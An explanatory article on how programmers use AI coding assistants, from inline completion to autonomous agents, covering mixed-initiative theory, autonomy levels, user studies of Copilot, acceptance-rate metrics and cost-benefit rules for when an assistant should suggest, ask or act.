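# How programmers work with AI coding assistants, from autocomplete to autonomous agents

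## What does it mean for a coding assistant to hold the initiative?

An AI coding assistant is a program that writes or changes code for a programmer. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text and code to continue whatever text it receives. The early assistants finished the line a programmer was typing. Later ones answered questions in a chat window. The newest, called agents, take a task in ordinary language, edit the files, run the tests and return a finished change. Use of agents has spread quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a large developer survey in which 31% of respondents used them in 2025, and a smaller follow-up that put the figure at 59% in April 2026.

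As coding assistants have developed from autocomplete into autonomous agents, programmers have handed many decisions over to them. Someone still has to check whether the code is correct, and researchers are increasingly studying how well people do this when they have made fewer of the decisions behind it.

### From the editor to the release

Programmers check their code at particular points in their work. They write it in plain-text files, usually in an editor that also flags errors and helps track down bugs. They group related edits into a commit, a recorded step that has a short description and that the team can later undo. Before or after committing, they run tests, small programs that feed the code known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. On a team, each person works on a branch, a separate line of the project's history, so that unfinished work doesn't disrupt anyone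 else.

When the work is ready, its author opens a pull request, asking colleagues to look at the change before it joins the main version. In this code review, the colleagues read a diff, which shows the lines that the change adds, removes or alters, and either ask for corrections or approve. Merging then adds the change to the main branch, which the team eventually packages as a numbered release for its users.

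A mistake generally causes more trouble the further it moves along this route. In the editor, the programmer can fix it with a keystroke. In review, it takes up a colleague's attention and requires a second round of work, and after a release it can harm users too.

### Four kinds of tool

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) give a short history of coding assistants in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. In June 2022 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many software projects keep their code, launched GitHub Copilot, the first widely adopted assistant to use a language model. It offered inline completion, in which code appears at the cursor as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores it.

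After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, programmers used chat assistants to explain unfamiliar code, find bugs and write short pieces of code, then copied the answers into their own files. In September 2023, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, an editor designed around AI, brought chat into the editor. The assistant could then read the project's code without programmers pasting it in, but they still had to apply its answers themselves.

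From early 2025, several products could work as coding agents, which search the project, edit several files, run commands and tests, and repeat these steps until they treat the task as finished. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) similarly defines a software agent as one that plans and acts by itself, using tools, towards a user's goal, and excludes programs that only complete code. An agent is synchronous when the developer is present and can watch or interrupt it. An asynchronous agent takes a task, works unattended and returns a finished change. GitHub introduced an asynchronous agent on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue (a written description of a task), as they would to a colleague, and the agent works on a rented machine in the cloud and puts its commits into a draft pull request.

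The tools also differ in how much of the process from writing code to releasing software they cover. In the scheme of Demirer and colleagues, completion helps only with writing code. Synchronous agents produce code and whole files under the developer's supervision, and help with commits and pull requests, for instance by summarising changes. Asynchronous agents produce the commits and pull requests themselves. No tool in the scheme handles the final stage, release, and Demirer and colleagues say this partly explains why they found much larger gains in code written than in software released.

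### Where the idea of initiative comes from

The question of whether the person or the program should lead is much older than AI coding assistants. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang and Arkin, 2015) traces the term "mixed-initiative" to 1970, when Carbonell used it to describe a teaching program that held a dialogue with students. Mixed-initiative interaction became a sizeable research programme in the 1990s, while software designers were arguing over "agents". Some wanted agents that would watch what users did and act for them. Others distrusted such agents and wanted better menus, icons and windows, so that users could do things directly and stay in charge.

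In 1999 the computer scientist Marti Hearst introduced *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, as a possible way out of the quarrel. She described a flexible strategy in which the person and the computer each contribute what suits them best, when it is most useful. James Allen, who wrote the opening essay, added a condition that is important for coding tools. In the most general case, the roles aren't fixed in advance but are "opportunistically negotiated" during the work, as quoted by Jiang and Arkin.

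*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a working example of this, LookOut, which ran on top of Microsoft's email and calendar software. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule an appointment based on it. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the appointment, choosing the option with the greatest expected benefit to the user after accounting for the harm of a wrong guess. If it could work out the week of a meeting but not the day, it displayed the week and left the rest to the user.

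Several of Horvitz's twelve principles concern what happens when the program guesses wrong. Users should be able to start and stop the service quickly. A poor guess should do little harm. When a guess is uncertain, the program should do less but do it correctly, because undoing work takes a lot of effort. Inline completion satisfies these principles fairly well, because a programmer can reject a suggestion by continuing to type. An agent's edits to a dozen files are harder to reject.

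Researchers never settled on a definition of initiative. Jiang and Arkin list three definitions from earlier work on dialogue alone: control over the flow of the conversation, the exercise of the power to perform a task, and seizing the conversation by putting forward a goal. Chu-Carroll and Brown (1997) had already objected in *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* that tracking who leads the conversation is not enough to describe how people collaborate. Their objection also applies to programming. A developer may type every message in a session with an agent, and so lead the conversation throughout, while the agent picks the data format, the files to change and the tests to run.

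In programming, it is useful to define the holder of the initiative as whoever decides, at a given moment, what happens next in the work. A program holds the initiative when its output determines the next step and no person chose that step. This describes the flow of control and doesn't imply that the program has wishes or intentions. An interaction is mixed-initiative when person and system can each start, steer or hand over steps of a shared task.

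Jiang and Arkin divide a robot's mission into setting the goal, planning and execution, and ask who may take charge of each. Coding work can be divided the same way. With inline completion, the programmer sets the goal, makes the plan and does most of the execution, with some help from the assistant. With an asynchronous agent, the programmer sets the goal, and the agent plans and executes. Jiang and Arkin are stricter than most about the word "mixed", which they reserve for parts of the work where each side has the authority to seize control from the other. Many of the robot systems they surveyed failed that test because a human could take over from the robot but not the reverse. Coding agents mostly fail it for the same reason. A developer can interrupt an agent, but an agent given a doubtful instruction can only ask about it or carry on. The human therefore has formal authority over every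 part of the work, but using it depends on someone noticing a problem in time.

### Levels of automation and the roles of the user

Engineers who study how people work with machines have instead graded how much the machine does. Their scales derive from a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank made for remote-controlled undersea work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies a separate scale to each of four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. An agent that may read the whole project and propose a plan, but must wait for permission to edit, is highly automated in the first two functions and hardly at all in the fourth, a difference that a single autonomy rating would hide.

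Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A programmer who no longer writes a function has to read the one the assistant wrote, which takes a different skill and which some people enjoy less.

The scale that researchers now most often apply to agents looks at the person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers mean it to operate without the user's involvement, and they name five levels after the role that remains for the user:

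- An operator plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request or makes suggestions that wait for approval. Feng and colleagues place "copilot" products here.
- A collaborator plans together with the agent, divides the tasks, and can take over the agent's share by hand at any time.
- A consultant gives preferences and direction while the agent plans and does the work. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no means of editing the result directly.
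- An approver hears from the agent only when it cannot go on alone: it lacks a password, has reached a dead end, or needs a signature for a consequential step.
- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

The step from consultant to approver is easy to miss because the agent stops to ask the user in both cases. Feng and colleagues follow one request, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI, through all five levels. The agent may ask a consultant what the finished document should be like, whereas it asks an approver to accept a casual, bullet-pointed format it has already chosen. Only the consultant shapes the decision. Feng and colleagues worry, reasonably, that approvers will drift into "meaningless rubber stamping".

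They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. In their worked example, the model, tools, computer and request stay the same at every level, and only the points where the agent involves the user change. A designer can require a very capable agent to consult the user before each action, or let a weak one run unsupervised on a small, well-defined job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act at all. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background has a lot of autonomy and little agency.

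Feng and colleagues accept that an agent's capability influences its autonomy, but argue that designers can still choose how much autonomy to give it. Their argument is convincing, but it is less useful for predicting what designers will choose, because a more capable agent gives everyone a stronger reason to let it act without asking.

The five roles have caught on as a way of classifying systems. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations create for internal use, adopts all five and pairs higher levels with stricter controls. The roles have worked less well as questionnaire options. In a small pilot with three developers, Wu and colleagues found that participants struggled to interpret the options and took a long time to do so. They replaced the roles with a five-point scale running from close human supervision to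 independent work by the agent. The participants probably had trouble because a developer may be an operator, a consultant and an approver on the same day, using the same software. Asynchronous agents also fit the roles awkwardly, because the user's role changes during the task. While the agent runs, the user is close to an observer, though often not watching. Once the pull request arrives, the user becomes an approver with full power to reject it.

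### One change, four ways

Suppose a programmer has to add a date filter to a company's web page of orders, so that the sales manager can see only those between two dates. The job is small, but it involves choices. The program can ask the database for only the matching orders, or it can load every order and hide the unwanted ones in the browser, which works well with two hundred orders but badly with two million. Each order also carries a time as well as a date. If the program treats "31 March" as the first instant of that day, a filter for March drops nearly everything sold on the 31st. The page still loads and the filter seems to work, but the totals are a little low.

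With inline completion, the programmer has already decided to change the database query. She opens the right file and types the name of a new function, and three or four grey lines that would finish it appear in the middle of code she has just been reading. The tool chose when to make the suggestion, so it has a little of the initiative, but nothing enters the file until she accepts. If the comparison with the end date is wrong and she notices, she corrects a character or two. If she misses the error, it goes into her file, but she knows that the function exists and what she wanted from it.

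With a chat assistant, she pastes in the page's code and asks how to add a date filter. She starts the exchange, but the reply already contains an approach she did not choose: load all the orders, then hide some in the browser. She accepts that approach if she copies the code. The code appears in a block with an explanation, probably apart from the files where it will have to work. She can object before anything changes by asking again or closing the window, and by then she has spent only a few minutes reading a bad answer. Once she has pasted in the code and adjusted her own code around it, backing out means abandoning the approach as well as deleting code.

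With a synchronous agent, she types the same request, and the agent then begins nearly every step. It searches the project, finds the query, the page and the existing tests, edits four files, runs the tests, and edits again when one fails. She sees messages, diffs and occasional requests for permission to run a command. She can interrupt at any time, provided she is watching and understands what she sees. The faulty comparison is now one line among perhaps eighty, and by the time she spots it, other edits may depend on it. She can restore the files from the project's history, but that will not reverse what a command did elsewhere. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the code.

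With an asynchronous agent, she writes two sentences in an issue, assigns it and turns to something else. The agent chooses the approach, makes the edits, writes tests and opens a pull request. She then gets a notification and sees a diff, a summary and a list of passed tests. The agent decided whether the end date includes the whole day without asking her. It may also have written a test that expects the wrong total, in which case the test passes because of the mistake. She may be able to check on the run and stop it, but the arrangement is meant to work without her doing so. Her first natural chance to object is the review, when the agent has already made every decision and she has to reconstruct them from the result. Catching a mistake then takes reading the whole change and another round of work. If she misses it and merges, the manager's March report will be missing a day.

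Her one earlier chance to prevent the problem was in the issue, where writing "include all orders on the end date" would probably have been enough. But she would have had to think of the problem before seeing any code, whereas with inline completion she had the code in front of her while she was thinking.

Who holds the initiative affects how many chances a person has to catch the date error, and how much work already depends on it when they do. The asynchronous agent is not necessarily more likely to make the error. A strong model working alone in 2026 may well get the date wrong less often than the completion tools of 2022 did.

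A product's name doesn't identify the mode a programmer is using, because one product can offer several. GitHub Copilot began as inline completion and now also offers chat and both kinds of agent. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, can work step by step with a developer or complete a larger task independently and return a pull request. As Demirer and colleagues remark, the distinction between the two kinds of agent depends more on the task and the degree of supervision than on the technology. The programmer with the date filter could use all four modes in one afternoon without changing products. A finding about "Copilot users" is therefore of little use without knowing which mode they were in, and comparisons should be made between modes rather than products.

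| Mode | Who starts the step | Who picks the approach | What the human sees | When the human can object | What a mistake costs by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline completion | The programmer, by typing; the tool times the suggestion | The programmer | A few lines at the cursor | Before the code enters the file | A keystroke or a small correction |
| Chat assistant | The programmer, by asking | The assistant proposes, the programmer ratifies | A block of code with an explanation | Before copying the code across | Minutes of reading; more after pasting |
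| Synchronous agent | The programmer starts the task, the agent most steps | Mostly the agent | Messages, diffs and permission requests as they come | At any time, if watching | Edits across several files, and any effects of commands |
| Asynchronous agent | The programmer assigns the task, the agent starts every step | The agent, within the written task | A finished diff, a summary and test results | In the issue beforehand, then at review | A full review and another round; wrong figures for users if merged |

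## How do programmers work with inline code suggestions?

In the date-filter example, the programmer using inline completion had decided to change the database query before any grey text appeared. People also use completion when they have no plan, and the suggestion then supplies much of the approach. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) built an influential theory of inline suggestions on this difference. Programmers in acceleration mode know what to write next and use the assistant to write it sooner, while those in exploration mode are unsure how to proceed and use the assistant to find out.

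### Acceleration and exploration

Barke and colleagues illustrate the modes with two invented programmers, modelled on sessions they had watched. Axel, who is confident in Python, is solving a puzzle whose input contains rules of the form "AB => C". He has already broken the puzzle into small jobs, starting with reading the rules from a file. He writes a comment describing their format, starts the function and pauses for a second. Copilot displays the rest of the line in grey, a call that splits the rule at the arrow. He was about to type the same thing, so he presses Tab almost at once. He may see a dozen suggestions while writing this function, and he dismisses the ones he doesn't want by continuing to type.

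Emily knows Python too, but she needs a histogram and has never used matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. She doesn't know which functions to call or how to break down the task. She writes a comment describing the plot she wants, then opens a separate pane that lists up to ten alternative suggestions. She reads the first three carefully and, because they all use similar calls, decides that the approach is right. She copies the part she likes best, then checks it by running it and looking at the chart. Some real participants also took repetition as a sign that a suggestion was sound. Repetition is weak evidence, because all the suggestions come from one model and can share a mistake.

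Barke and colleagues developed the theory by watching 20 people program with Copilot in Python, Rust, Haskell or Java. Each session lasted about an hour and included a short training task, 20 to 40 minutes of programming while talking aloud, and an interview. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers start without a hypothesis, tag their recordings with descriptive labels, and group the labels into a theory while they are still collecting data. The first participants worked on parts of a chat program. By the end of the eighth session, the researchers had seen two patterns and designed a task to test them. Participants first wrote a function for the Fibonacci numbers, a sequence most programmers know, and then plotted the results with matplotlib, which they didn't know well. All four people who tried the task accelerated through the first half. A last task included a ready-made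 test case so the researchers could see how people checked their code. The researchers stopped at 20 participants, when new sessions no longer surprised them.

People went into acceleration mode when they could break the work into small, well-understood pieces. Knowing the method mattered more than knowing the language. One participant who was uncomfortable in Python still accelerated because they had worked out the steps. People explored when they didn't know where to begin, or when code misbehaved and they couldn't tell why. Participants who were excited about Copilot often let it lead before trying the problem themselves, and one of them made less progress than anyone else on the same task. Most people moved back and forth between acceleration and exploration.

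Programmers had usually asked for a suggestion when they were exploring, but suggestions often interrupted them when they were accelerating. In exploration mode, 57.2% of prompts were comments addressed to Copilot. In acceleration mode, only 13.1% were, while 71.4% were code that the participant was in the middle of writing. This helps explain why long suggestions annoyed people who already had a plan. One participant looked at a sixteen-line suggestion for four seconds and said, "Oh God, no." Three of the nine people who had used Copilot before the study had since turned it off, partly because it distracted them.

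Accelerating programmers checked a suggestion by glancing at it for features they expected, such as a particular function name or a loop, and rejected it if they were missing. Exploring programmers read suggestions line by line, looked things up in the documentation, ran the code, or relied on the editor to flag type errors. They were also more willing to keep code that was only roughly right. One accepted a 40-line block because it was close enough to modify. This is risky because errors are harder to find in code you didn't write. Another participant accepted code that opened a file only for reading, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. The participant spent a long time adding unrelated code, never found the cause, and didn't finish.

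Barke and colleagues then coded the recordings with a fixed set of labels and timed each activity. Participants spent 248.6 minutes exploring and 104.7 accelerating. People with professional experience in the language spent more time accelerating than the others, and so did people who had used Copilot before. The totals also reflect the choice of tasks, since two of the four depended on unfamiliar libraries. Unexpectedly, running the code took up a larger share of checking time in acceleration mode than in exploration mode. The researchers attribute this to exploration, where code is often too incomplete to run and careful reading takes up much of the checking time. The result therefore doesn't mean that accelerating programmers checked more thoroughly.

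One of the researchers also applied the same labels to five livestreams of people programming with Copilot. Streamers with well-defined tasks mostly accelerated, and the two with open-ended tasks mostly explored, so the pattern also appears outside a laboratory. But because the labels were already based on two modes, this test was very unlikely to reveal a third.

### Accepting first and checking later

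Barke and colleagues had to infer what participants were doing, whereas Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, had 21 people from their own organisation label their sessions themselves. Each participant spent up to 20 minutes on a task with the August 2022 version of Copilot, then immediately watched a recording of the screen. The recording was split into short segments wherever Copilot had displayed a suggestion or the participant had accepted or rejected one. Participants assigned each segment to one of twelve states, which the paper calls CodeRec User Programming States (CUPS), such as writing new functionality, verifying a suggestion, writing a prompt, or waiting for a suggestion to appear. The twelve states seem to have been enough, because participants typed in a state of their own only three times in 3,137 labels.

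Verifying suggestions took more time than any other activity, at 22.4% of the average session. Writing new functionality came second at about 14%. All the activities that exist only because of the assistant, including waiting for suggestions, prompting and editing suggestions, added up to 51.5%. Because everyone in the study used Copilot, this figure doesn't show how much time it added or saved overall, and some of that time presumably replaced typing or searching the web. Eleven of the 21 participants had never used Copilot before, and the time spent verifying varied widely from person to person.

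One of the states, "deferring thought for later", covers accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it but intending to do so afterwards. This can be sensible. Copilot often suggested code one line at a time, and in one session it suggested a call to a cost function before suggesting the function itself, so the participant couldn't yet judge the call. Others accepted a suggestion just to read it in the editor's usual colouring instead of plain grey. Length doesn't seem to have been the reason for deferring, as deferred suggestions were about as long as those that people verified first. Many deferred suggestions did need attention, as participants went on to edit 53% of them, compared with 18% of those they had already verified.

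The usual measure of verification, how long a suggestion stays on screen before the programmer accepts it, underestimates the time spent when programmers defer checking until after they accept. For deferred suggestions, the mean was 3.25 seconds and the median 1.99. When Mozannar and colleagues included the later checking, the mean rose to 15.21 seconds and the median to 6.48. Even when participants had verified a suggestion before accepting it, they went back to it 19% of the time, which raised the mean from 3.96 to 7.03 seconds.

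When participants accepted a suggestion intending to check it later, they checked it immediately afterwards in 53.2% of cases. The figures don't distinguish between the remaining suggestions they returned to later and any they forgot. Pressing Tab therefore doesn't show that a programmer has checked the code. The consequences are fairly limited with inline completion, because the programmer is still working in the same file and may well notice the line again.

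### Preferred, but not clearly faster

*Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022) compared Copilot with IntelliSense, the editor's older completion tool, which lists valid names and fills in one at a time. The 24 participants, nearly all students, each did one Python task with each tool. The three possible tasks were editing a table of data, extracting the links from a web page, and plotting a graph. Participants had 20 minutes per task and could search the web.

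Nineteen of them preferred Copilot and 23 found it more helpful, but they were not significantly faster or more successful with it. They failed five tasks with Copilot and two with IntelliSense. The tasks they completed took an average of 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds without. The p-value for the difference in times was 0.53, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about half the time. The averages also leave out people who didn't finish, and there were more of them with Copilot. With only eight attempts at each task with each tool, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

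Participants liked Copilot mainly because it gave them somewhere to start and saved them from searching, but the starting point wasn't always good. In the link-extraction task, Copilot gave one participant a regular expression, a compact pattern for matching text. Regular expressions are a poor way to find links in a web page, and a library that parses the page's structure would have been better. The participant kept trying to repair the pattern and ran out of time. Three of the five Copilot failures began with incorrect code like this. These participants noticed that something was wrong but underestimated how long it would take to fix.

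In Barke and colleagues' terms, the student was exploring, and had adopted the approach in the first suggestion. So programmers can give up some control over the approach even when a tool only completes code. Vaithilingam and colleagues also saw people put off checking. One accepted code without knowing quite what it did and said, "I'll figure it out later". Only ten of the 24 participants said they felt more confident about Copilot's code than about IntelliSense's, so many of those who preferred Copilot did so without trusting it more.

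### What acceptance rate measures

Companies most often report the acceptance rate for code completion, which is the share of suggestions shown that programmers accept. It is easy to collect and is somewhat related to how productive people feel. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) matched the usage records of more than 2,000 Copilot users with their survey answers. Acceptance rate predicted perceived productivity better than any other measure they tried, including how much of the accepted code was still there ten minutes later.

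The fuller account, *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, reports an acceptance rate of 27% and a correlation of 0.24 between acceptance rate and perceived productivity, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation between people. The paper suggests that the survival of accepted code was a worse predictor because a suggestion can be a useful template even if the programmer then rewrites most of it. This is plausible and fits how exploring programmers behaved in the study by Barke and colleagues. But it also means that a manager can learn very little from the acceptance rate about whether the accepted code was correct.

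The acceptance rate also varies for reasons unrelated to the quality of the suggestions. Among Copilot's American users, it was 21.2% in working hours and 23.5% at weekends, while the model stayed the same. Less experienced developers accepted a larger share of suggestions. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tend to involve developers and projects that already had high acceptance rates. Some rejections don't reflect a judgement of the suggestion at all. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) concluded from its pilot studies that people who dismissed a suggestion within 0.3 seconds had done so blindly.

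Acceptance rates also depend on whether one counts suggestions or lines. Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues (2025), in *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo*, found that developers at the business-data company Zoominfo accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines. They must have favoured shorter suggestions, much as participants did in acceleration mode three years earlier.

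A company can raise its tool's acceptance rate without giving programmers any more useful code. Suppose a tool shows a programmer 100 suggestions and she accepts 30. If it had hidden 40 of the suggestions she rejected, the rate would have been 50%, and her file would contain the same code. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) tested a model at JetBrains, which makes programming editors, that filters out suggestions users seem likely to reject. Acceptance rates rose by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language. The share of code that came from completion fell by 10% to 14%, although these falls were not statistically significant. The filter probably spared users some distractions, but the higher acceptance rate didn't mean that the assistant was writing more of their code.

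Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, measured whether people noticed bad suggestions. They gave 55 students on a first-year course a completion tool that ran on Gemini 3 and suggested one line at a time. Occasionally they had it suggest a line that didn't fit, such as one that counted down where the student needed to count up. Students who pressed Tab more often also accepted far more of these planted lines, with a correlation of 0.73, partly because someone who accepts nearly everything will accept the planted lines too. Accepting them was only weakly related to how many tests the finished program passed. Students could repair a bad line later, and 22 of the 55 passed every test.

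The students' acceptance rate also depends heavily on how acceptance is defined. On average, they accepted about 17 suggestions with Tab and left them alone, accepted nearly 18 more and immediately edited them, and ignored about 36. They occasionally typed a suggestion out by hand. The acceptance rate was roughly 25% if only untouched suggestions count, and roughly 50% if the edited and deleted ones count as well. Hutchison and colleagues classed an immediate edit as a form of rejection, whereas JetBrains counts any suggestion taken with Tab as accepted, so it is risky to compare published rates without checking which definition each one uses.

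### From the next line to the next edit

Since 2022, many editors have added next-edit suggestions, which *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) distinguishes from completion at the cursor. A next-edit tool uses the programmer's recent changes and the wider project to predict her next change, which may be elsewhere in the code. For instance, if she adds an end-date parameter to the function behind the date filter, the tool might suggest updating each call to that function. She still accepts or ignores every edit, but the tool now influences where she works as well as what she writes.

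This probably changes what she has to check. With ordinary completion, she can compare a line with what she meant to write. After a run of next-edit suggestions, she also has to check whether the tool missed a place that needs editing, and no grey text will mark it. It is also uncertain when the tool should suggest an edit. *Next Edit Prediction* (2025) describes a model that treats a pause in typing as a cue to suggest an edit, and acknowledges that the user may not have a related edit in mind. Someone like Axel may pause because he expects the rest of the line, and someone like Emily because she is thinking.

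Researchers have tested these tools mostly on changes whose purpose is already settled. In the user study for *EditFlow* (2026), participants received a detailed description of the change and the first edit, and had to find and make the rest. One task involved eight changes across four files. This is a fair test of whether the tool speeds up work, but not of how people use it to explore options. *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits via Interleaving Neural-based Induction and Tool-based Deduction* (2026) describes a study of 24 students that compared another such tool, TRACE, with Cursor and with CoEdPilot, an existing edit-suggestion system, by the average time people took. Time is a reasonable measure if the aim is to speed up routine edits, but it doesn't show how carefully people read each edit.

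For next-edit tools, *NES* (2025) reports adjusted acceptance rates of 43.44% for suggested edits and 51.55% for suggested locations, well above the usual figures for completion. But its researchers warn against comparing raw rates even between next-edit tools, because some make many small suggestions unprompted while others wait for the user to describe a change.

Researchers have remeasured the acceptance rate more often than any other finding from 2022. It was 27% for Copilot users in early 2022, 33% at Zoominfo in 2025 and about 31% at JetBrains in 2026, even though models improved enormously over that period. Many other things affect the rate, so these figures don't show that suggestions failed to improve. Hutchison and colleagues confirmed with a recent model that people often edit a suggestion straight after accepting it. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurements of verification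 time, or the comparison of checking in the two modes, with current completion tools. The figure of 22.4% of time spent verifying therefore describes Copilot in August 2022. Better suggestions could have reduced it since, or longer ones increased it.

### Are two modes enough?

Barke and colleagues' sample gives some reason for caution. Fifteen of the 20 participants were academics, and 11 were new to Copilot. They worked for less than an hour on tasks the researchers had set, which mostly involved writing new code. Programmers who maintain a large, familiar program for years may develop habits that such sessions can't reveal. Later researchers have tended to use the two modes as terms without testing them. Mozannar and colleagues, for example, present their twelve states as a more detailed description of the same activity.

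Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2023), in *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want*, watched students on an introductory programming course use Copilot for the first time and found two further patterns, shepherding and drifting. De Moor and colleagues summarise shepherding as slowly accepting one suggestion after another, and drifting as following suggestions that don't match what the student intended, who then gets stuck in a cycle of debugging the result.

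Prather and colleagues also noticed students typing out a suggestion character by character instead of pressing Tab. Hutchison and colleagues found the same habit three years later in 34 of their 55 students. It doesn't look like acceleration, since it saves no typing, or much like Emily's search through alternatives. Perhaps students type the line as a way of reading it. It was the only behaviour Hutchison and colleagues measured that was associated with accepting fewer of the planted lines.

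These patterns don't refute the theory, because a student who shepherds or drifts broadly doesn't know how to proceed. But they suggest that exploration covers two different situations. Emily couldn't have written the histogram code herself, but she could read it, run it and tell whether the chart was right, none of which a drifting student can reliably do. The two modes depend on whether the programmer has a plan, but whether she could recognise a wrong answer without one matters at least as much for how well she checks the code.

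## When should an assistant suggest, ask or act without being told?

A completion tool has to show suggestions at some pauses in typing but not at others. An agent given a vague instruction has to either ask for clarification or choose one interpretation and continue. In 1999 Horvitz derived a rule for such choices for LookOut, his email and calendar assistant, and coding-tool researchers still build on it.

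### Acting or doing nothing

The rule compares the user's expected gain from each option. Suppose the programmer has just added the date filter to the orders page. The page also has a button that exports the orders to a spreadsheet, and the assistant estimates a probability p that she wants the export filtered by the same dates. If she does, changing the export brings her a benefit B. If she doesn't, the change leaves her worse off by C, because she has to notice and undo it. Doing nothing leaves her where she was, so it counts as zero.

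On average, acting is then worth pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive whenever p is greater than C/(C + B). Suppose, for illustration, that a correct guess saves her 10 minutes (B) and a wrong one loses her 6 (C). The threshold is 6/16, or about 0.38, so the assistant should act even if its guess is somewhat more likely to be wrong than right.

Horvitz's own version gives a separate value to each of four outcomes: the program acts or doesn't, and the user wants the service or doesn't. B and C are differences between these values, and both change with the circumstances. The threshold rises when the user is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted action is then more disruptive, and falls when the user is in a hurry and would lose more if help never came. Horvitz also recorded how long people read an email before they turned to the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, up to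 a point, so LookOut could wait longer before offering help with a long message.

### Asking first

The assistant can also ask the programmer whether she wants the export changed, and change it only if she says yes. If the burden of answering is q, asking is worth pB − q, which is better than doing nothing when p is greater than q/B. Acting without asking saves her the question but risks the mistake, so it is better than asking only when (1 − p)C is less than q, that is, when p is greater than 1 − q/C.

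Suppose the question takes her one minute. Asking is then better than staying silent when p is above 0.10, and acting is better than asking when p is above 0.83. The old threshold of 0.38 no longer matters, because it falls in the range where asking is best. But if the question took more than 3.75 minutes, asking would never be the best option with these values of B and C, and the assistant should stay silent when p is below 0.38 and act when it is above.

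The cost of 6 minutes assumes that she notices the unwanted change. If she doesn't, her colleagues will start working from spreadsheets with orders missing, and it might take an hour to trace the problem and repair the damage. With C at 60 minutes, the threshold for acting without asking rises from 0.83 to about 0.98. If she notices some unwanted changes and misses others, C is an average of the two costs:

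| Unwanted changes she notices | Average cost of an unwanted change | Act without asking if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 minutes | 0.83 |
| 9 in 10 | 11.4 minutes | 0.91 |
| Half | 33 minutes | 0.97 |
| None | 60 minutes | 0.98 |

An assistant that is 95% sure should therefore act for a programmer who notices nine mistakes in ten, and ask one who notices half of them. The right amount of initiative depends on both how good the assistant is and how well the programmer catches errors. A better model is right more often, which is a reason to let it act. But a programmer who leaves more of the work to it may notice fewer of its mistakes, and each mistake would then do more harm on average.

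All this assumes that p is accurate. LookOut estimated it with a text classifier that was first trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, and kept learning from what the user did. An overconfident assistant will act too often no matter where the designer sets the thresholds.

### Learning when to hide a suggestion

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which Horvitz co-wrote, applies the same reasoning to Copilot. It compares showing a suggestion with showing nothing by the programming time each takes. If Copilot shows nothing, the programmer just writes the code. If it shows a suggestion, she may have to wait for it to appear, and she spends some time checking it. She then either accepts it, perhaps with edits, or rejects it and writes the code herself.

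In a slightly simplified form, showing the suggestion saves time only if the probability that she accepts it is greater than

(checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time).

For example, if she needs 5 seconds to check the suggestion, 1 second to wait for it, 35 seconds to write the code herself and 11 seconds to edit the suggestion, the threshold is 6/24, or 25%. These numbers are also made up, and real ones are hard to get. The researchers' best model of checking time explained only 13% of the variation, and they expected editing and writing time to be even harder to predict. So they focused on the probability of acceptance, which they could learn from the accept and reject decisions Copilot already recorded.

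They called their method conditional suggestion display from human feedback, or CDHF. It works as follows:

1. Two models learn to predict acceptance from past sessions. The first sees only the code and the programmer's recent actions. The second also sees the suggestion, including its length and Copilot's reported confidence in it.
2. When the programmer pauses, the first model makes its prediction before Copilot has generated anything. If the prediction is clear enough, it settles the matter. A programmer who has just rejected 30 suggestions in a row probably won't accept the next one, so there is no point in generating it.
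3. If the first prediction is unclear, Copilot generates a suggestion, and the second model decides whether to show it.
4. The designers choose the cut-off points using separate data, so that programmers would have rejected at least, say, 95% of the suggestions that the system hides.

The data covered two weeks of Python programming by 535 people at Microsoft, who saw 168,807 suggestions. In sessions held out for testing, one setting hid 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. It also avoided generating 12.9% of suggestions. A more aggressive setting, which always generated the suggestion before deciding whether to hide it, hid 52.9%, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those.

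The second result is less impressive than it looks, because programmers reject most suggestions anyway. They accepted 22.5% of the suggestions in the test data. The aggressive filter would have hidden about a fifth of those accepted suggestions, and the cautious one about 6%. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the aggressive filter would have raised the acceptance rate to 45.6%, but warn that this figure is probably too high. Subtracting the accepted suggestions that the filter would have hidden lowers the rate to about 38%.

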